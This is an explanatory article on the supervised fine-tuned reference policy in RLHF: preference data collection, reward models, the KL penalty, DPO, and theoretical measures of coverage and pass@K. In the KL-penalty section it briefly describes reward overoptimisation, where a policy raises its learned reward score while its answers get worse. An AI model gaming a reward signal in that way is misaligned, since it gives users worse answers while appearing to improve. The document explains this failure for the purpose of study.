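# The supervised fine-tuned reference policy in RLHF, and how its coverage limits preference learning

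## What is the reference policy, and what does RLHF use it for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People read two or more responses to the same request and mark the best one, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Developers use RLHF because most people can recognise the better of two answers even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The method is limited because people can only judge responses that some model has produced. In the usual setup, RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to imitate example answers, called the reference policy, and this model also produces the responses that people judge. If it almost never gives a certain response, people will almost never compare that response with others.

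A preference label is therefore weaker evidence of an answer's quality than it may seem. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct, and sometimes all of the alternatives are wrong. Suppose somebody asks a model for a wedding toast, and every toast it writes opens with a dictionary definition of love. Labellers can pick the least clichéd one. They might much prefer a toast that opens with a story about the couple, but the labels won't record that preference because they were never shown one.

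### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A language model fits this definition. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives π(y|x), the probability that the model gives exactly that response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this setup in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where they applied human preference learning to the pretrained model GPT-2. The action is the entire response, and the reward arrives once, when the response is finished.

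Any particular 200-token response has a tiny probability, even if it is an ordinary answer. So a "rare response" has to mean a rare kind of response, such as toasts that open with a story. The probability of a rare kind is almost never exactly zero, so the model could in principle write the better toast, but it might take a million attempts.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known version of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors provided all the feedback.

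Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the demonstrations, which raises the likelihood of the demonstrated answers. Because a policy's probabilities sum to one, this lowers the total probability of all other answers, which can include good answers that no contractor wrote. The loss on held-out demonstrations started getting worse after one pass over the data, but the team ran 16 passes because the extra ones improved both reward-model scores and human ratings.

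For each of the roughly 33,000 training prompts in the comparison dataset, a contractor then ranked four to nine sampled responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. Most of the responses came from the supervised models, and some came from models further along in training.

Suppose a certain kind of response makes up one millionth of what the SFT model writes. Even if the contractors read nine responses to each of the 33,000 prompts, or about 297,000 in total, the expected number of that kind would be 0.3, so the dataset would most likely contain none. Researchers use the word *coverage* for how much probability a model gives to the responses that matter, especially the good ones.

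The next step turns the pairs into a reward model, a network that scores any response. That takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here r(x,y) is the reward, a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted split between them is even. With a gap of 1, people are predicted to choose the better response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to the reward of every response doesn't change them.

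Fitting the reward model r_φ, where φ stands for the network's weights, means minimising

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))]

where y_w is the response that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and E is the average over all the preference pairs. The loss is small when the network scores winners well above losers. Ouyang and colleagues started from the SFT model, removed its output layer, and trained the rest to return a single score. In a cross-validation test their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. That sounds mediocre, but the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

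The loss includes only responses that people compared. If nobody compared a toast that opens with a story, the network will still score it, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of toasts.

Last comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy in small steps to maximise

E[r_φ(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

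The prompts x come from a dataset (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), and the responses y are sampled from the policy π itself. The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference policy π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from π_ref is penalised. In InstructGPT, π_ref was the SFT model.

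RLHF uses the penalty mainly because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. On other text, a policy can keep raising its score while its answers get worse, a failure known as reward overoptimisation. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied. In their experiments on writing style, the labellers judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

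Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the demonstrations, so a better measure of what preference learning added is the comparison with the SFT model, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time.

### The best policy the penalty allows

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows what the reference policy does to the outcome. Fix a prompt x and a reward function r, and gather both terms of the objective under one logarithm:

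E[r(x,y)] − β E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) )]

The expression under π(y|x) is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), fixes that. Call the result π*. The objective then equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second piece does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are the same. So the best policy is

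π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert uses the term "reward-tilted reference" for the policy obtained by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

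For responses that are merely rare under the reference policy, the damage depends on β. If the reference makes a common response a million times more likely than a rare one, the rare one needs a reward advantage of β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, to be equally likely under π*. At β = 0.1 that is 1.38, which is high but plausible, since a response with that advantage wins about 80% of comparisons under Bradley-Terry. At β = 1 the rare response would have to win all but one comparison in a million.

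So with a small β, a poor reference does fairly little harm to the policy the formula gives. But the formula assumes that the reward function is right about the rare response and that training reaches the optimum. The reward model was probably never trained on a comparison involving that response. PPO learns from responses that the policy samples, and at the start of training the policy will hardly ever sample a one-in-a-million response.

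### Skipping the reward model: DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the same formula backwards. Solve it for the reward and it reads

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Replace π* with the policy being trained, π_θ, put the difference into the reward-model loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

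L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )]

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the likelihood of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

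The reference policy appears in both logarithms of this loss. The derivation works for any reference policy, but Rafailov and colleagues wanted it to match the model that wrote the compared responses. They used the SFT model when it was available and otherwise approximated it by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses.

### Three jobs, sometimes for different models

The classic pipeline uses the SFT model to initialise training, supply responses for comparison, and anchor the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a single model for all three, and also took the reward model's starting weights from it. For summarisation this model was GPT-2 as pretrained, and for the style tasks it was GPT-2 with further training on books, so it was not an SFT model in the InstructGPT sense.

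Mathematically, different models can do these jobs. The KL penalty needs a model whose probabilities we can compute, but the compared responses can come from any source. In the main experiments of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, while the responses in each new preference pair come from two other models, both from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

The training of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, separates the jobs further. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think. For the smaller model, SFT used roughly 2.27 million examples, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000, and other language models wrote the reasoning in them. DPO followed, with 200,000 prompts. For each one, Qwen3 32B wrote the "preferred" response and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the "rejected" one.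 Nobody compared the two responses; the stronger model's answer was assumed to be better. Reinforcement learning came last, on about 105,000 prompts, with rewards from automatic checks for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and from a language model judge for general chat.

| Training run | Starts from | Who writes the responses | KL anchor | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarisation | Pretrained GPT-2 | The same GPT-2, and in some runs the updated policy too | The same GPT-2 | Human choices |
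| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | SFT model | Mostly SFT models, some RL-trained ones | SFT model | Human rankings |
| Ettinger and colleagues, DPO stage | SFT model | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | SFT model, the usual choice in DPO | Assumed from model strength |
| Ettinger and colleagues, RL stage | DPO model | The current policy | None | Automatic checks and a model judge |

Olmo 3, in the last row, has no anchor, which is a recent change even within its own laboratory. Its predecessor, the 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), was still trained with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty for Olmo 3 to allow less restricted updates, and found that this didn't lead to overoptimisation or unstable training.

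By 2026 several recipes for training models to use software tools had also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Lambert lists GLM-5, which removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which are trained without any reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. He argues that automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, so there is less need to keep the model close to a reference policy. That argument does not apply to human preferences, where training still relies on a learned reward model to approximate people's judgments. Lambert notes that it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from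 people.

Removing the KL penalty leaves the reference policy's other two roles in place. Training still starts from some checkpoint and learns from the responses that this checkpoint and its successors generate. In Olmo 3's RL stage, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm discards any group whose responses all receive the same score, because it provides no training signal. If the starting model fails a problem on every attempt, that problem drops out of the update, with or without a KL penalty.

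## Which pairs of responses do people actually compare?

Labellers mostly compare responses from the same model or from closely related models. If a model gives a certain kind of response one time in a thousand, labellers occasionally see one, but it is almost always paired with an ordinary response rather than another of the same rare kind.

### Who wrote the responses

Ziegler and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, in which labellers saw the start of a passage, or an article to summarise, and picked the best of four outputs from one model. In some runs they also judged the policy's newer outputs as training went on, which helped with summaries but not with style. Samples from a single model are often similar, which makes choosing hard. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

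*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used a wider mix. For each Reddit post, labellers compared pairs of summaries drawn from the current policy, the initial SFT policy, various baselines and the post's writer. The team had no systematic plan for the mix and chose whatever seemed best at the time. The published label counts for the final reward model total about 64,700 comparisons. About 44% include the poster's own summary, 41% pair two samples from the same policy, and 23% include a summary from a policy trained with PPO (the groups overlap).

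The posters' summaries are useful for coverage because a person can write something that the model almost never would. But each post had only one human-written summary, so people always compared it with a model's.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked only model outputs, mostly from the supervised models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected comparisons for its chat model on a much larger scale, with 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered fresh comparisons with its latest models. As the models improved, annotators more often rated the two responses as nearly equal.

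In the safety part of that dataset, many prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs. The annotators still had to pick one, so in those pairs they could only choose the less bad of two unsafe responses.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) keeps the basic procedure and runs it for six rounds. Each pair came from two different models, which could differ in their training data and in strengths such as coding. Annotators also edited some of the winning responses, and the edited version ranked above both originals. Editing can add a response that no model would have sampled, but an annotator who starts from a toast with a dictionary definition will probably improve the toast and keep the definition.

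### How often a rare response gets compared

Suppose a rare kind of response has probability p on every prompt, and a labeller sees K independent samples. The chance that at least one sample is of that kind is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The samples form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. In any one pair, the chance that exactly one response is of that kind is 2p(1 − p), and the chance that both are is p².

Take InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts again, with nine responses to each. The expected counts are:

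| Probability of the rare kind | Prompts where it appears | Pairs with a different kind | Pairs with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,854 | 23,522 | 119 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 296 | 2,374 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 238 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.000001 |

So a one-in-a-thousand kind of response gets many comparisons with ordinary responses and about one with another of its kind. If the kind becomes ten times rarer, comparisons with ordinary responses fall tenfold, while comparisons within the kind fall a hundredfold because their number depends on p². For a one-in-a-million kind, a team would need about 111,000 prompts to expect one such response, and about 28 billion to expect one pair.

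If only one in a thousand toasts opens with a story, the labels can show that people prefer story toasts to dictionary toasts, but they give almost no evidence about which of two story toasts is better. A policy that has learned to write story toasts needs that evidence to improve further.

Even a much larger dataset may contain very few pairs in which both responses are of a rare kind. Meta collected about 43 times as many comparisons as InstructGPT had prompts, but with only two responses each time. If the probability p of a response being of the rare kind were 0.001 for every prompt, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would contain about 1.4 such pairs on average.

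The odds change when the two responses in a pair come from different models. If one model writes story toasts 0.1% of the time and the other does so 10% of the time, about one pair in ten contains at least one story toast. Only one pair in 10,000 contains two, because the two probabilities multiply.

### The choice of prompts

The calculation assumes that p is the same for every prompt, which is never true. Suppose the average is still one in a thousand, but the rare kind of response occurs on only 1% of the prompts, where the model produces it 10% of the time. It appears on about 202 of the 33,000 prompts, fewer than before, but the dataset contains about 119 pairs in which both responses are of the rare kind, instead of one. The number of such pairs depends on the average of p², which, for a given average p, is larger when the probability is concentrated on a few prompts.

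The choice of prompts therefore strongly affects which pairs of responses people compare. A team that wants people to compare two story toasts can look for prompts that already tend to produce them, such as "write a toast about how Ana and I got lost in Lisbon". This helps little if nobody thought to include such prompts.

The documented projects chose their prompts in quite different ways. For InstructGPT's comparison training set, Ouyang and colleagues took 26,584 prompts from customers trying an earlier version of the model, and contractors wrote the other 6,623. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and allowed at most 200 per user so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. Requests to generate text made up 46% of the comparison prompts, and requests to extract information from a text only 2%.

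Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from approved Reddit forums and removed posts on topics such as suicide and graphic sex. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, starting with simple ones and writing harder ones as the model improved.

### The number of responses and the temperature

Labellers spend their time reading, so it makes sense to hold the number of responses they read fixed. If they read 297,000 responses, a team can show them nine for each of 33,000 prompts or two for each of 148,500. Either way, about 297 of those responses should be of a one-in-a-thousand kind. Showing nine at a time pairs each of these rare responses with eight others, which gives the 2,374 mixed pairs in the table. Showing two at a time gives only 297 mixed pairs, and the expected number of pairs in which both responses are rare drops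 from 1.2 to 0.15.

The count of 2,374 mixed pairs overstates the advantage of long rankings, because the pairs come from only 296 rankings and are worth a good deal less than 2,374 separate judgements would be. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so correlated that shuffling them together as separate examples made their reward model overfit in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. Meta instead collected comparisons of two responses at a time, mainly to get a wider variety of prompts.

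Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Before each token, the model computes a score for every candidate. Sampling at temperature T divides these scores by T, which is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 makes rare tokens rarer, and a temperature above 1 makes them more common.

The sampling temperature T can have a large effect. Suppose the first token of a toast determines whether it opens with a definition or a story, and the definition is 1,000 times as likely at T = 1. The definition is then about 19,000 times as likely at T = 0.7 and a million times as likely at T = 0.5, but only about 200 times as likely at T = 1.3.

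Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit summaries, and 0.5 for news summaries. They built this setting into the starting model, so it also sharpened the reference policy in the KL penalty. They did this to improve sample quality, and Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that their models did best in evaluation at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes rare good responses more likely, but it also makes rare nonsense more likely.

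Meta varied the temperature when it sampled responses for annotators. In a separate test, it drew up to 100 responses per prompt and recorded the highest reward-model score. For the model after RLHF, this score peaked at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta drew 10 to 100 samples. No people judged these samples, so the higher scores may partly come from the reward model's mistakes on unusual text.

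### What gets removed before anyone looks

Teams also filter responses before labelling. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations that ended neatly, so they kept sampling until they got one with a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, then cut it off there. One of these tasks was to write vividly descriptive prose. Labellers never saw a single long descriptive sentence running past 24 tokens, so their comparisons couldn't show whether they would have liked one.

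Filtering can also make labellers more likely to see rare responses. For part of their data, Stiennon and colleagues drew between 8 and 512 summaries from a supervised model, scored them with an earlier reward model, and showed labellers only the highest-scoring one. If one summary in a thousand is of a certain kind, a pool of 512 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, compared with 0.1% for a single sample. Labellers will see that kind far more often than with ordinary sampling if the reward model ranks it first, but even less often if the reward model ranks it low. The reward model makes this ranking after training on few examples of that kind. Only about 330 of the 64,700 comparisons used the largest pools.

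### What is known about current practice

The usual advice is still to compare responses from the model in training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this on-policy data, but uses the term more loosely than reinforcement learning researchers do. He means that the responses should come from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest checkpoint. Companies that sell human labels deliver them in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Buyers tend to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems. An inexperienced team may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons on models it has little confidence in, because the contract is already running.

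*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sampling four to eight responses per prompt, from several models and at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, on the grounds that preferences between similar responses are uninformative. This is textbook advice and doesn't show what any particular laboratory does. The guide puts the price of a human comparison at $2 to $5. At that price, a team showing two responses at a time would have to spend $2 million to $5 million, on a million comparisons, to expect one in which both responses are of a kind that appears once in a thousand samples.

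The large laboratories mostly don't disclose what they do now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews public documents for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. Most of the detail about preference data dates from 2022 and 2023, and later documents give much less or none. Throughout, the documents give little detail about how developers choose prompts and filter data. Only Anthropic had published its comparisons, about 160,000 from an early project. Its document for Claude 4 mentions workers who select preferred outputs, but Chalkidis found no explanation of how training uses human data in that document or in OpenAI's document for GPT-5.

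As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent releases of human comparisons are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Many newer teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of collecting human comparisons, while others reuse public ones. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, reuses four public datasets, adds AI annotations, and selects some pairs by difficulty. In reused data, the p that determines which responses appear is that of the models that wrote them, and the model being trained may have a very different p.

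## How is a reference policy's coverage defined and measured?

Definitions of coverage compare the reference policy with a target policy, usually the one that training is meant to reach. They all start from the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is how many times as often the target π gives response y to prompt x as the reference does. The higher the ratio, the less well the reference covers that response.

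Suppose somebody asks a model whether they can end a lease early, and every answer is one of three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Reference | Target | Ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.900 | 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Careful | 0.099 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Expert | 0.001 | 0.8 | 800 | 6.68 |

Modest differences in reward are enough to produce this target. By the formula for π*, it is the best policy at β = 0.1 if a careful answer has a reward 0.22 higher than a plain one and an expert answer has a reward 0.89 higher than a plain one. With a gap of 0.89, people would choose the expert answer over the plain one only 71% of the time. But 16 samples from the reference have only a 1.6% chance of including an expert answer, and even 1,000 samples have only a 63% chance.

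### From every policy to the best one

The strongest condition is global coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a single bound C on the ratio for every response and every possible policy π. For any response y, one possible policy always gives y, and its ratio for y is 1/π_ref(y|x). So the reference has to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. In the lease example, C is 1,000 because of the expert answers.

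For a real language model, C is extremely large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most one, so at least one response has a probability of about 10^−940 or less. Most of these responses are gibberish that nobody wants the model to cover. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, calls this kind of condition "fairly strong" and hard to satisfy. The condition still matters because some guarantees for DPO depend on it.

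Song and colleagues use a weaker condition that bounds the ratio only for policies in a "KL ball" around the reference, meaning those whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most ε. In the example, when ε is 1, a policy in the ball can give expert answers up to 22% of the time, so the bound is about 221. The target has a KL of 5.13, and the smallest ball containing it has a bound of about 812. Once ε reaches 6.9, the ball includes the policy that gives only expert answers, and the condition is as demanding as global coverage.

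A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference and still give some responses far more often than the reference does. Song and colleagues point out that if the divergence is at most ε and the policy gives a response probability q, the ratio of q to the reference's probability can be as large as exp(ε/q). With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.01, that is about 22,000, so the policy could give 1% of its answers in a style that the reference almost never uses.

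The weakest of the three conditions requires the reference policy to cover only the best policy. It doesn't need to cover gibberish, because the best policy never produces it. The coverage coefficient is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is 800 in the example. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines the equivalent for general reinforcement learning and notes that it is often much smaller than the coefficient for all policies.

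The largest ratio can come from a response that hardly matters. If the target gives some odd answer one time in a billion and the reference gives it one time in 10^15, the coefficient is at least a million, although losing that answer would make no noticeable difference. Theorists therefore also average the ratio over the target's own responses. The odd answer adds only 0.001 to this average. In the lease example, the average is 640, not much below 800, because the target gives the badly covered answers most of the time.

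### Coverage when the data are comparisons

These ratios apply to single responses, but people's comparisons only give information about differences in reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define coverage relative to a baseline policy π′. As *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes it for prompts and responses, their coefficient is the largest value, over all the reward functions r under consideration, of

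E[Δ*(y,y′) − Δ_r(y,y′)] / √E_μ[(Δ*(y,y′) − Δ_r(y,y′))²]

or zero if that is larger. Δ* is the true difference in reward between two responses and Δ_r is the difference according to r. In the numerator, y comes from the target and y′ from the baseline. In the denominator, μ is the distribution of the pairs that people compared. The coefficient is large if a reward function can be nearly right on the compared pairs and badly wrong about how much better the target is.

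In the lease example, suppose the reference is the baseline and supplies both responses in every pair. About one pair in 500 then contains an expert answer, so a reward model that scores expert answers one point too low and everything else correctly has a root-mean-square error of only 0.045 on the compared pairs. But it underestimates the target's average advantage over the reference by 0.8, which is about 18 times as large. No other reward function on these three kinds of answer gives a larger ratio, so the coefficient is about 18.

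### Do the features vary?

The analysis above assumes that expert answers are unrelated to the others. But real reward models generalise, so comparisons of plain and careful answers may provide some information about expert ones.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define coverage in terms of features, which are numbers that describe a response. They take the covariance matrix V(π) of the features under each policy, which records how much the features vary and vary together. The coefficient is the smallest C for which

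V(π*) ⪯ C · V(π_ref)

The symbol ⪯ means that, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the target is at most C times the variance under the reference. Kim and colleagues show that this C never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be far smaller.

Suppose the only feature that matters is how much of the relevant law an answer explains, scored 0 for a plain answer, 0.25 for a careful answer and 1 for an expert answer. The coefficient is then about 19 instead of 800. If reward is proportional to this feature, an expert answer's advantage over a plain one is four times a careful answer's, so comparisons between plain and careful answers are enough to work it out.

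Song and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation with simulated preferences. They gave each of 100 responses 16 features, made reward a linear function of the features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and RL with a reward model raised its probability. In a second simulation, 500 responses had no features in common and the comparisons covered only half of them. DPO then raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

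Feature coverage is the most promising of these definitions, but it depends on having the right features, and nobody can list those in advance for a neural network. If tenants like expert answers because they name the exact form to file, and the more common plain and careful answers never do, then comparisons among the common answers can't show how much tenants value that feature, because it doesn't vary among them.

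### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the single worst ratio with a curve. For a target π and a model π̂, which here is the reference policy, they define the coverage profile as

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

where x is a random prompt and y is the target's response to it. It is the share of the target's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so smaller is better. In the lease example Cov_100 is 0.8, because expert answers make up 80% of the target and are 800 times too rare. Cov_1000 is 0. The odd one-in-a-billion answer would add at most a billionth to the profile at any N.

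The N in Cov_N corresponds roughly to a number of samples. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues assume that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and is known exactly, so their results don't involve human preferences or a learned reward model. They prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, the best of 2M · log(1/ε) samples has an average reward within Cov_M + ε of the target policy's. Conversely, for any N, some reward function makes the average reward of best-of-N fall short of the target's by at least half of Cov_2N.

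Suppose an expert answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, so the target averages 0.8. With 100 samples, the second result guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.4 for some reward function. For the reward used here, best-of-100 averages only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.70. With 1,000 samples the average rises to 0.63, still below the target even though Cov_1000 is zero. The first result guarantees an average within 0.01 of the target's after about 7,400 samples. N therefore gives the right order of magnitude for the sampling budget, but a team needs several times N samples to be safe.

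The coverage of a model fresh from SFT is usually measured against the distribution of its demonstrations, so its coverage profile can look good even if the model almost never gives a kind of answer that was rare in the demonstrations. If only 10% of the demonstrations are correct, the part that the model covers badly might include many of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues account for this by multiplying the possible error by ten. If one demonstration in a thousand is excellent, the factor for excellent answers is a thousand.

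### Why average likelihood is a poor guide

The SFT loss, cross-entropy, equals KL(π ‖ π̂) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model, where π is now the distribution of the demonstrations. KL is the mean of the log ratio log[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x)], while the coverage profile measures how often that log ratio is at least log N, so KL can improve while the coverage profile gets worse.

Suppose 1% of the demonstrated wedding toasts open with a story. Model A fits the other 99% almost perfectly but gives story toasts a total probability of one in a trillion. Model B gives every demonstrated toast 60% of its probability in the demonstrations and puts the remaining 40% on nonsense. Model A has the lower KL divergence, 0.22 against 0.51. But 1,000 samples from model B have a 99.8% chance of including a story toast, while 1,000 samples from model A almost certainly include none.

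A low enough KL does guarantee some coverage. Write t for the ratio π/π̂. The average of 1/t over the target's responses is at most 1, so KL is at least the average of log t − 1 + 1/t. That expression is never negative, and it grows with t once t is above 1. The responses with t ≥ N make up a share Cov_N, so they alone contribute at least Cov_N · (log N − 1). Rearranging gives, for N greater than e,

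Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ π̂) / log(N/e)

In the lease example, KL is 5.13. At N = 800 the bound is 0.90, close to the true value of 0.8. At N = 100 the bound is 1.42, which is useless because the share can't exceed 1. At N = 1,000 it is 0.87, although the true value is 0. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is almost exact for some pairs of models, so no better general formula based on KL alone is possible.

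The bound gets worse for long responses because KL adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then guarantees that Cov_N is below 10% only when N reaches around e^101. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs, final KL grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile stayed about the same. A small share of the problems were too hard to learn, and longer paths raised the KL on those problems without making them a larger share of the data.

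In another of their graph experiments, KL and coverage moved in opposite directions. Each prompt described a graph with eight layers of four nodes between a start and an end. Four paths were valid, but the demonstrations followed only one, chosen by a fixed rule. In 90% of the graphs, the rule picked odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers, and in the other 10% it did the opposite. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two types of graph apart, but this was too hard for the model to work out. Because the researchers had written the rules, they could compute KL and coverage exactly and check every answer automatically.

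KL kept improving during fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first, then declined as the model got worse on the rarer type of graph. KL and the coverage profile predicted success in N attempts about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for large N.

As a simplified example, suppose the model can't distinguish the two graph types and must split its probability between the two rules. An even split gives each correct path half the probability it should have, with a KL of 0.69. A 90/10 split lowers KL to 0.33, but on the rarer 10% of graphs it gives the correct path only a tenth of the probability it should have, so Cov_5 rises from 0 to 0.1. First-try accuracy rises from 50% to 82%, while the chance of at least one success in eight tries falls from 99.6% to 95.7%. A team that chose between these two models by cross-entropy or first-try accuracy would pick the one with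 worse coverage.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same conflict in a similar task. Standard SFT had the best cross-entropy and first-try accuracy, but three variants that stop training on examples the model already fits did much better than standard SFT with eight tries.

### What can be measured

Most of these quantities cannot be computed for a real model. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coefficient for the best policy depends on a policy nobody knows yet. The coverage profile requires the target's probabilities, and nobody can state the probability that a contractor would write a particular 200-token answer. When the target is itself a language model, such as a teacher whose outputs a smaller model imitates, developers can compute the ratio for any sampled response, though the sample may not include the response with the largest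 ratio.

When a program can check answers, developers measure pass@K instead. If the model answers prompt x correctly with probability p(x), the chance that at least one of K samples is correct is

pass@K(x) = 1 − (1 − p(x))^K

and, as *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes, researchers evaluate this over a set of problems to get the fraction solved at least once. Malladi and colleagues point out that with rewards of 0 and 1, pass@K is exactly the average reward of best-of-K. If K is close to the number of responses that RL samples per prompt, it also measures how often training gets a correct response to learn from.

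Accuracy on one try doesn't determine pass@K. A model that solves each problem 25% of the time has a pass@16 of 99%. A model that solves half the problems 50% of the time and never solves the rest also has 25% accuracy on one try, but its pass@16 is 50%.

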